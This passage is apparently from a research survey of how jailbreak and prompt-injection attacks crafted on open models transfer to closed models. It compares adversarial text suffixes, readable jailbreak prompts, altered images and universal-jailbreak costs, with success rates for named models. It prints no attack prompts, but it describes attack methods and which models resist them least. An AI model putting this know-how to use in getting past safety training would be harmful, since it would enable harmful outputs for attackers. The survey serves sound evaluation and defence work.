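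The clearest recent test of suffixes is *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026). It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings or team messages for a user. After each run, a program inspects the simulated workplace to see whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, for example by sending money, so no model or person has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

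Hofer and colleagues made suffixes on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and replayed them on seven other models. Some suffixes were made for one task, while others had to work across many.

On Qwen3 4B itself, the task-specific suffixes succeeded in 61.3% of runs and the general ones in 47.5%. On two much larger Qwen models, the rates were about 25% for task-specific suffixes and 30% to 36% for general ones. A version of the largest Qwen model that reasons at length before acting was slightly more resistant, with a rate of about 22% for both types. The suffixes transferred very little outside the Qwen family. Success rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were 1.9% for task-specific suffixes and 7.7% for general ones.

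The low rates are convincing because the researchers chose cases that favoured the attacker. They replayed suffixes only on 20 combinations of user task and planted instruction where the attack had worked on Qwen3 4B at least some of the time. Over all 80 combinations, the suffixes succeeded in 23% to 24% of runs on Qwen3 4B and in less than 1% on GPT-5.

The same selection makes the rates within the Qwen family look higher than an attacker could expect on a random task. The suffixes may also not account for all of that success. A planted instruction with no suffix worked on Qwen3 4B in about 25% of the team-messaging runs and 20% of the banking runs, though almost never in the other two workplaces. The transfer comparison does not include instructions without suffixes, so it can't show how often the larger Qwen models would have followed them.

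The attacker in this test also had only one small surrogate, whereas Zou and colleagues had optimised on several models at once. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that using several might increase transfer between families. They also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. Other attacks in the competition may have transferred, so this doesn't give a transfer rate, but it does show that failure to transfer is not limited to one method of making suffixes.

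### Prompts that people can read

Prompts in ordinary language have done much better. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026, a different group from the Lin and colleagues who wrote about overfitting) tested jailbreaks crafted on the open model Qwen3 8B against two closed reasoning models. These readable prompts succeeded on 64.0% of requests with OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.0% and 2.7% for suffixes made with the 2023 method. Five other methods, all of which produce more or less readable text, succeeded on 14.7% to 52.0%.

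The suffix rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash is close to what Hofer and colleagues found for the same model, though one study tested jailbreaks and the other prompt injection. Both used small Qwen3 models as surrogates.

However, the comparison between suffixes and readable prompts mixes success on the surrogate with transfer. The suffixes worked on only 21.3% of requests (32 of 150) with Qwen3 8B, compared with 96.0% for the new method. Lin and colleagues say that they replayed the successful prompts, but they seem to have calculated transfer rates over all 150 requests, including those for which they had no successful prompt to replay. Every transfer rate they report is a whole number of 150ths, and no whole number of successes out of 32 comes to the 2.0% reported for suffixes.

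On that reading, the share of successful prompts that transferred can be worked out:

- For suffixes, 3 of 32 worked on o4-mini (9%) and 4 of 32 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (13%).
- For the new method, 96 of 144 worked on o4-mini (67%) and 107 of 144 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (74%).
- For PAIR, an older method in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, 28 of 48 worked on o4-mini (58%) and 41 of 48 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (85%).

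Readable prompts still transfer far better than suffixes, but the gap is smaller than in the published rates. The new method transfers about as well as PAIR. Its published rate is higher mainly because it works on the surrogate more often, 96.0% of the time compared with 32.0% for PAIR.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of closed models. They crafted prompts on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, and selected 40 that had produced the most harmful kind of answer. They sent these unchanged to five closed models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5. A score of 4 meant nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow after a little more research, and 5 meant a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

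Counting a score of 4 or more as a success, 36 of the 40 prompts worked on GPT-4o mini, 28 on GPT-5 and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash. Only 7 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference too small to be meaningful. Claude Opus 4.7 refused outright 26 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 25 times, while none of the other three models did so more than four times. Even with a sample of only 40 prompts, the difference between providers is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 55% to 82% on GPT-5 and about 9% to 32% on Claude Opus 4.7.

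OpenAI made both the surrogate and GPT-5, but the prompts worked equally often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so sharing a developer gave no visible advantage here. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the Claude models' resistance to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or a separate filter.

In the same study, the success rate depended heavily on the target model. Prompts found on Qwen3 8B worked only 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120B, while prompts found on gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on Qwen3 8B. A difference in the two models' resistance to attack can probably explain this gap. A similarity measure such as the neighbour score can't, because it is the same in both directions.

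*JailBound*, from November 2026, used a different surrogate, Qwen2.5 14B, and also had its lowest success rate on a Claude model. It started from readable jailbreaks and optimised parts of them by machine, so its prompts fall between ordinary language and suffixes. Averaged over its two sets of prompts, the success rate was 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, lower than on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same comparison, the rates for six open models ranged from 41.2% to 60.6%. According to the study, the closed models may have resisted the attacks better because of filters, model size or safety training, but its experiments can't separate these explanations.

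Hofer and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed fewer than 2% of their injections. The gap between this rate and 20.8% fits the general pattern that readable text transfers better than suffixes, but the two studies also measured different things. An injection succeeds only if the agent takes a particular action with the right details, such as paying a particular account.

### How far the rates can be compared

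The table gathers the rates for closed models. They are not directly comparable, because the studies used different requests and different rules for success.

| Study and kind of text | Surrogate | Closed targets and success rates | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco | From 2.1% (Claude 2) to 86.6% (GPT-3.5) | A reasonable attempt to comply, with any of four suffixes |
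| Xu and colleagues, one suffix | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% | A harmful answer, according to GPT-4 Turbo and a person |
| Hofer and colleagues, suffixes for prompt injection | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9% and 7.7% | The agent carried out the planted instruction |
| Lin and colleagues, suffixes | Qwen3 8B | o4-mini 2.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.7% | A harmful answer, according to GPT-4 |
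| Lin and colleagues, readable prompts | Qwen3 8B | o4-mini 64.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3% | A harmful answer, according to GPT-4 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, readable prompts | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o mini 90.0%, GPT-5 70.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 70.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15.0% | A score of at least 4 out of 5 from gpt-oss-120B |
| *JailBound*, partly readable prompts | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2% | An unsafe answer, according to a trained classifier |

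Some of the studies replayed only prompts that had already worked on the surrogate. This is a reasonable way to measure transfer, but it overstates how often an attacker with a fixed list of requests would succeed. In the *ContextualJailbreak* study, the search on gpt-oss-120B reached the top score for 72% of its 50 requests. If 70% of those prompts then worked on GPT-5, the attacker would get harmful answers to about half of the 50 requests. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure would be about 13%. These estimates are rough because prompts that scored 4 on the surrogate might transfer too.

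Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues chose the 40 prompts because the judge had given the answers full marks, so the 40 may include prompts whose answers it scored too generously. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model they had used to craft the prompts, and they used it again to score the closed models. They name systematic bias in the judge as a limitation and leave checks by people and by other judge models to future work.

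The choice of threshold matters even more. When only a score of 5 counts, the rate falls from 90.0% to 27.5% for GPT-4o mini, from 70.0% to 17.5% for GPT-5, and from 70.0% to 22.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two Claude models drop to 7.5% and 5.0%. All of these prompts had scored 5 on the surrogate, so even when a prompt transferred, the target's answer was usually less complete than the surrogate's.

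Lin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, on 100 sampled answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers on 96 of them. But the readers only had to say whether an answer was harmful, which is easier than saying whether it would help someone carry out the request. Even with a good judge, the suffixes' success rate on o4-mini is uncertain, because it is based on three successes and one misjudged answer would change it by a third.

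The classifier in *JailBound* receives only the model's answer, without the request. It can detect that an answer looks unsafe, but it can't determine whether the answer addresses what the attacker asked. This matters for prompts that a machine has partly rewritten, since the rewriting may have changed their meaning. In a separate test on the surrogate, a second judge model produced the same main ordering of the methods, but it also received only the answer.

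None of the scoring rules for jailbreaks required checking that the instructions were correct. The injection study used the most objective rule in the table and also has some of the lowest rates. Lenient judges do not explain the whole difference in rates, because Lin and colleagues found a large gap between suffixes and readable prompts even though they applied the same judge to both.

Several targets are old or small. GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are mainly of historical interest, and GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and the Gemini Flash models are, or were, their developers' cheaper options. The best evidence about leading models comes from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but all three developers have since released stronger models. Attack success rates may be higher or lower on those successors. *JailBound* found a higher rate for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

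The most common omission in these studies is a baseline. Only Zou and colleagues report how often the closed models complied with the unaltered requests.

In *JailBound*, the starting prompts already worked on 15.7% to 35.4% of requests with the six open targets before any optimisation on a surrogate. The optimised prompts succeeded 20 to 28 percentage points more often. *JailBound* gives no starting figure for the closed models, so some of the prompts that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have worked without optimisation.

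*ContextualJailbreak* reports a baseline for its surrogate, gpt-oss-120B, but not for the closed models. When the researchers sent gpt-oss-120B plain requests, none of its answers scored 4 or more. In another experiment, they sent it only the last message of each prompt, and 48% of the answers scored at least 4. The paper calls both direct requests and doesn't explain why the results differ. The likely reason is that the request is worded differently in the last message. If so, simple rewording may account for a good part of the success on GPT-5.

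A less likely explanation is that the models would have answered the harmful requests without crafted prompts. GPT-5 would have to answer most of them exactly as asked, when an open model from the same developer answered none. The suffix results offer a similar rough check for o4-mini. It answered only 3 of the 32 requests that came with a suffix, and probably wouldn't have answered many of them without one, unless the suffixes made it more likely to refuse. The high rates for readable prompts on OpenAI's and Google's models are therefore hard to dismiss, though their exact size is uncertain.

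### Stand-ins and attackers

An open model can also help an attacker by writing the attack prompts, rather than by serving as a surrogate for the target. The open model proposes prompts, the closed model answers them, and the open model uses the answers to improve its next attempt. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained language models for this kind of work in 2025 and called them investigator agents. Success rates from such systems measure direct attack, not transfer. The provider can see every attempt.

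Hofer and colleagues used the same simulated workplaces to test both replayed suffixes and readable injections, which a language model wrote and refined against each target. The readable injections succeeded in 44.6% to 45.2% of runs on Qwen3 4B, about twice the rate for suffixes. On GPT-5 they succeeded in 4.5% to 4.7% of runs, compared with less than 1% for suffixes from open models. With several attempts per task, the general version of the attack worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations. Attacks on GPT-5 failed partly because it often asked for more details before acting, which stopped the attack whether or not GPT-5 had recognised it.

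The attacking model in these tests was GPT-5, so the attack did not depend on open weights. Success did depend on the attacking model's capability, and the rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5 mini wrote the general injections. Safety training also hindered the attack, because the attacking model sometimes refused to write an injection and occasionally wrote one that warned the target about the attack. Open models may have an advantage here, since their users can remove the refusals.

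Several of the transfer studies use open models both to write the prompts and as the surrogate. *ContextualJailbreak* used Qwen3 8B to write the prompts and gpt-oss-120B as both the surrogate and the judge. *JailBound* trained one version of Qwen2.5 14B to write its starting prompts and used another as the surrogate. The success rates measure the whole system, so they can't show what the surrogate alone contributed.

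These experiments also do not show how much an attacker needs the weights. The search behind *ContextualJailbreak* used only the surrogate's answers, so the researchers could in principle have run it on a closed model through an API. Using an open model let them try up to 100 prompts per request without a provider watching. This helped because the search had reached the top score for only 28% of requests after ten attempts, compared with 72% after 100.

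Even for suffixes, gradients may matter less than their role in the original method suggests. In two of the four workplaces, Hofer and colleagues compared the usual gradient-guided search with one that chose its changes at random. The random search succeeded in about 33% of runs on Qwen3 4B, and the gradient-guided search in about 25%. The random search still used the model's internal probabilities to decide which changes to keep, so it would not work on an API that returns only text.

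Lin and colleagues used information from inside the surrogate to guide their search for readable prompts. When they replaced it with a judge's score of the surrogate's answers, the success rate on Qwen3 8B fell from 96% to 88%. They did not report how the replacement affected transfer to the closed models.

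## Experiments with altered images

Images should suit surrogate attacks better than text does, since an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient gives, but experiments on models that accept images seem to contradict each other. A large study tested jailbreak images, which are meant to make a model give forbidden help, and found that they almost never worked on models the researchers had not attacked directly. Other researchers have altered images so that leading closed models describe them as something else entirely, usually more than half the time.

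### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that take pictures and text and answer in text. Such a model usually has three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small converter that puts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. The models tested combined different encoders, language models and training recipes, so the researchers could check which of these affected transfer.

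The researchers looked for single images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests. They attacked 30 of the models one at a time, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for how harmful and how useful they were. The image always worked on the attacked model, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked model.

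Schaeffer and colleagues also tried attacking several surrogates at once, as Zou and colleagues had with text suffixes. They made three images that each targeted a group of eight models. Each image broke all eight models in its group, even on new requests, but failed on every model outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

They then tested transfer under conditions that should make it easier. Four models had started out identical, and three of them were then trained on extra data. An image made on the fourth raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the fourth itself. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 87.5% on that version but only about 40% after three passes. By then the model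 already scored about 30% without an attack, so only about a sixth of the effect remained.

Images transferred strongly only when the researchers attacked eight models that were nearly identical to the target. Scores then came close to the maximum for every target except one, to which no image transferred. That target's converter was first trained alone, whereas the other models' converters were trained together with the language model from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way picture information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

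These results suggest that image jailbreaks are a poor way to attack a closed model, since outsiders don't have eight near-copies of one. But the study included no closed models, and the researchers explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable image attacks exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches.

They also suggested why their images might have failed. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images 512 pixels square, but only about 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 word-pieces. With so many images to choose from, a search can find one that works on eight models at once by exploiting the peculiarities of each, without finding a weakness that other models share. If so, adding more surrogates would not help much, but restricting the image might.

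### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) presents M-Attack, a method for making a closed model describe one picture as if it were another. It slightly alters the first picture until several open image encoders produce similar numbers for both. The paper reports success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

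A refined version, M-Attack-V2, appears in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The October 2026 version of that paper tests both methods on much newer models:

| Closed target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, larger test | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
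| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not reported | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 35% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 47% |

The main test used 100 pairs of pictures. The starting picture in each pair came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The researchers could change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. The target model then described both the altered picture and the picture it was supposed to resemble. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the targets, scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success.

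A description can pass that test while getting only part of the chosen picture right. The last column of the table counts only descriptions that matched every keyword people had written for the chosen picture. On GPT-6 Astra, 69% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 50% matched at least half and 20% matched them all. An attacker who only needs the model to name the wrong main object would therefore succeed far more often than one who needs it to describe the whole chosen scene.

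However, attacks rarely pass the similarity test by luck. As a rough baseline, an older attack that hardly works on current models scored between 0% and 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the same rule.

With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% rate on GPT-6 Astra runs from about 50% to 69%. Zhao and colleagues also report rates of 58%, 72% and 76% for GPT-6 Luna in different experiments that appear to use the same settings. Their larger test, with 1,000 pairs, gave somewhat lower rates on all five models it covered. A cautious estimate is that M-Attack-V2 works on about half of image pairs with OpenAI's strongest models in the study and on nearly all pairs with Grok 4.7.

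Smaller alterations work much less often against the most resistant models. When the researchers halved the limit to 8 steps, the success rate was 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 51% on GPT-6.1 Sol. At 4 steps, it dropped to 13% and 20%. Grok 4.7 still misdescribed 98% of pictures at 8 steps and 57% at 4.

People notice some of the changes but miss many. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered, and asked them to label each one as altered or clean. At the full 16 steps, participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean ones. At 8 steps, they spotted 27.4%. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, so someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice fewer.

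Longer reasoning did not protect the models. With GPT-5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of pictures at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It succeeded on 98% with OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image. In some cases o3 identified an area as odd and inspected it, but its final answer was still based on the altered content.

OpenAI's models have become harder to fool in this way, while Anthropic's have become easier. The original M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 95% of pictures, GPT-5 on 98% and GPT-6 Astra on 40%. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older and newer tests used different judge models, but a stricter or more lenient judge would probably push both companies' rates in the same direction. Neither paper explains the divergence. OpenAI may have changed its image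 encoder or how it trains it, and Anthropic's newer encoders may respond more like the open ones, but the companies' encoders are not public.

### What misdescription can and cannot do

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is among the easiest targets in these experiments, although Claude models were the most resistant to readable jailbreaks in the text experiments. The difference in model versions may contribute to this contrast, but it could also arise because a model that mistakes a dog for a clock has nothing to refuse. A jailbreak image has to make the model understand a harmful request correctly and answer it anyway.

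The 97% rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore doesn't measure how easily someone could use a picture to get weapon instructions from the model. Making a model misidentify an image could help a jailbreak if the refusal depended on the picture, such as when someone asks about a pictured object that the model would decline to discuss. But in most dangerous requests, the text is the harmful part.

Making a model misdescribe an image can also cause a different kind of harm. Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click. If a seller alters a product photo so that the agent mistakes the product for another, the agent may buy the wrong thing for its user without breaking a rule. A moderation system might describe a banned picture as harmless and let it through. In both cases the attacker is someone other than the user, as in prompt injection, and there may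 be no suspicious text for a filter to find.

The success rates that Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported may not carry over to agents. Both groups measured how models described images rather than what actions they took, and both altered the whole picture. Someone attacking a screenshot agent would usually control only one image on the page, and the surrounding text and other images could contradict it.

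Zhao and colleagues tested pictures from two fields where errors could have serious consequences. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of chest X-rays with GPT-4o, 83% with Claude 3.7 and 95% with Gemini 2.5. For overhead photographs, the rates were 93%, 73% and 97%. But the pictures they wanted the models to describe instead came from the same everyday collection as before. The results show that a model can mistake an X-ray for an unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice at once. A much more dangerous attack, which they did not test, would make a model overlook a tumour while describing the rest of the X-ray correctly.

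### Jailbreak images in 2026

Two studies from 2026 returned to the harder goal and tested closed models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to make a single image, which they paired with many harmful requests. Their method, UltraBreak, restricts what the image can look like, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested.

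On five other open models, UltraBreak succeeded on an average of 52.2% of requests from a standard set, compared with 6.0% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues found far less transfer. Cui and colleagues also tested an image made without the restrictions. Across four of the open models, the average success rate was 57.6% with the full method, 29.9% with the unrestricted image and 25.5% with no image. The unrestricted image added only about four percentage points, which supports the idea that earlier jailbreak images were not restricted enough.

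The results on closed models were much weaker:

| Closed target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 32.3% |

Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 50 requests. If so, the attack produced only five to seven extra answers per model. All three models were small and inexpensive, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the providers wouldn't block them. That helps explain why the models answered a fifth of the requests without any attack.

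The image may not account for the whole gain either, because UltraBreak also rewords each request. On one open model, the rewording alone raised the success rate on a different set of requests from 22.9% to 51.1%. Cui and colleagues do not report the effect of rewording alone on the closed models, so their results do not rule out that the image had little or no effect on those models.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues report higher success rates on stronger models. Between September and October 2026, they tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with images made using an open Qwen model. The attack succeeded on 41.9% of requests with GPT-5.6 and 47.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judged by GPT-6. For comparison, FigStep, an older attack that needs no surrogate because it puts the harmful request in the picture as text, succeeded on 17.3% and 19.7%, respectively.

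These rates reflect more than transfer, because the method also uses small predictors trained on which images the target refuses and which lead it to produce harmful answers. To train them, an attacker would first have to send the closed model a collection of jailbreak images, which the provider might notice. In tests on open targets, removing either predictor lowered transfer by 15 to 31 percentage points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unknown how much of the attack's success on those models depends on learning from their responses.

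The requests also vary in seriousness. Their 13 areas include financial advice, legal opinions and health consultations. Cui and colleagues had dropped these three from one of their test sets because models may reasonably differ on whether answering is harmful. Leaving them out barely changes the average success rates, which are then about 40% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But success was lower for plainly illegal activity, at 20.6% and 29.9%. The study doesn't report how often the two closed models answered the same requests in plain text, but three open models did so about 5% of the time.

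Neither study shows that a single reusable image can jailbreak a leading closed model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made a reusable image that worked on 34 of 40 new requests with the open model they made it on, and on 22 of 40 with another open model. They report no test on a closed model.

### Whether one explanation fits both results

Gupta and colleagues' account could reconcile these findings. They argue that altered images act like changes to a model's internal representation and so should not transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this closely. Transfer failed between models with separately trained converters, faded as further training changed the model, and failed completely when the converter had trained differently from the start. However, this fit is not independent confirmation, because Schaeffer co-wrote both papers and Gupta and colleagues developed their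 account partly to explain these failures.

The misdescribed pictures can fit the account, although they seem to contradict it by transferring to closed models whose encoders and converters outsiders have never seen. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog makes an encoder produce the numbers it would normally produce for a clock. Each developer has already trained its converter to pass "clock" on to its own language model, however that model stores the idea. The attack therefore only needs different encoders to respond similarly to the same pixels.

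A jailbreak image must also stop the language model from refusing, which ordinary pictures of dogs and clocks do not do. Developers have no reason to train their converters to preserve this effect, so numbers that suppress refusal in one model may have no effect in another. This would explain why the two kinds of attack behave so differently even though both begin with small changes to pixels. The explanation goes beyond what Gupta and colleagues proved, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

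If this explanation is right, jailbreak images should transfer better when they contain something that many models can recognise. Some evidence supports this. As Cui and colleagues restricted their image, patterns resembling letters appeared in it. They suggest that models respond similarly to such patterns because developers commonly train them to read text in pictures. FigStep, which uses images of actual writing, succeeded on an average of 66.5% of requests across five open models, close to UltraBreak's 71.1% on the same requests. However, FigStep needs a new picture for each request. In the text experiments, readable prompts also transferred far better than gibberish suffixes.

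Different encoders don't necessarily agree, however. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that an attack made on an open encoder must also affect the target's encoder, and the effect must then survive the converter and the language model. They compared which parts of a picture different models relied on most, taking the most important fifth for each. For LLaVA, an open model built on a CLIP encoder, and two CLIP encoders, the shared area was about 11% of the combined area, the same as for two randomly chosen fifths. This helps explain why many earlier attacks made on encoders failed on other models. It also means that M-Attack-V2's success probably doesn't depend on all models using the same parts of a picture. Models may reach the same description from different parts, or the importance maps may not accurately show what the models use.

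The evidence no longer supports the strictest version of the representation account, which holds that jailbreak images cannot transfer between separately developed models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested both UltraBreak and an earlier method called FORCE, which tries to stop an image from relying on one model's peculiarities. FORCE images made on a Qwen model succeeded on 66.1% of requests with InternVL3.5 and 74.6% with Gemma 3, two open models that answered only about 5% of plain requests. Two years earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no transfer between open models. The models, the requests and the judge have all changed since then, so the improvement can't be attributed to the attacks alone. Still, the earlier failures now look more like a limit of the methods than a fixed property of models that read images.

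## What tests of deployed systems show

Providers defend some topics much more heavily than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies described a model that his team jailbroke in about five hours for help with biological misuse but in about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A transfer rate averaged over many kinds of request may therefore be a poor guide to how often attacks transfer on the topics where a jailbreak would do the most damage. Tests that concentrate on those topics, with the provider's safeguards switched on, give a better estimate of the risk.

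### What a direct attack costs

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared four closed models on these same topics through their developers' APIs: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 reusable prompts. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

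The researchers used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A prompt counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests. To save money, the researchers first tried every prompt on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half. They then tried the remaining prompts on 24 requests, and used all 72 only for the prompts that passed that round too.

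An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. A universal jailbreak needs 54 successes out of 72, so occasional wrong passes could hardly produce one, and the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The judges did not check whether the instructions were correct.

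| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert prompts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI overstated the Grok result in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a prompt that is universal in at least one domain. The report's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak for biological threats on any of the four models. The report also gives a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one prompt but has to confirm that it works reliably. Outside biology, that attacker would spend $102 to $206 on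 Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of n randomly chosen prompts is universal, then with 95% confidence the share p of all such prompts that are universal is at most

p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 prompts, that bound is 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. But the bound applies only to someone who draws at random from the same techniques. People using other methods have broken both of the stronger models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable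 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

A model with no universal jailbreak can still answer many individual requests that it should refuse. For example, the image attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues worked on fewer than half of their requests to GPT-5.6, well below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

### The baseline a surrogate has to beat

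FAR.AI's attacks were all direct, so the results show what an attacker can achieve without a surrogate. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search using a model's internals or adapt to the target's replies, including the 2023 suffix method, because such searches cost too much to run at this scale.

About one random prompt in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preparing prompts on an open model raises an attacker's success rate only if a larger share of the finished prompts are universal on the target. The expert's prompts were not tailored to any model, yet 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so preparing prompts on an open model can add little to the expert's success rate.

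A surrogate would be much more useful against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where random search finds a universal prompt at most three times in 1,000. But FAR.AI's data suggest that transferring prompts to these models would be hard. Of the 448 prompts that were universal on the weakly defended Grok 4.5, none was universal on either of the two stronger models, though some may have worked on a few requests. Grok 4.5 is closed, so this was not a test of open surrogates, and many of the 448 prompts share techniques, so they don't amount to 448 independent trials.

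The Institute's testers, who also attack models directly, found a similar spread when they measured effort in hours. Davies said the latest models from some providers took them about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others about five hours. They had broken every model they tested. One model took ten minutes because a public attack worked on it, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. An attacker would reasonably try public attacks before setting up a surrogate.

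The main advantage of a surrogate is secrecy, which cost in dollars doesn't measure. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models. Its cost estimates cover API fees and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, but they don't include the accounts that a provider might close. An attacker who expects the provider to be watching might find a surrogate worthwhile even if it costs more and works less often.

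FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful test requests. It used three other open models to rate some of the requests, because closed models often refused.

### One prompt on 23 models

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, tested one prompt on many models, the opposite of FAR.AI's approach. The prompt is a reusable template that can hold any request. In September 2025, it took two to three hours to make the template reliable on a single model, and over the next three days it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time. The full test, published in 2026, covered 23 models from seven providers, but none from OpenAI.

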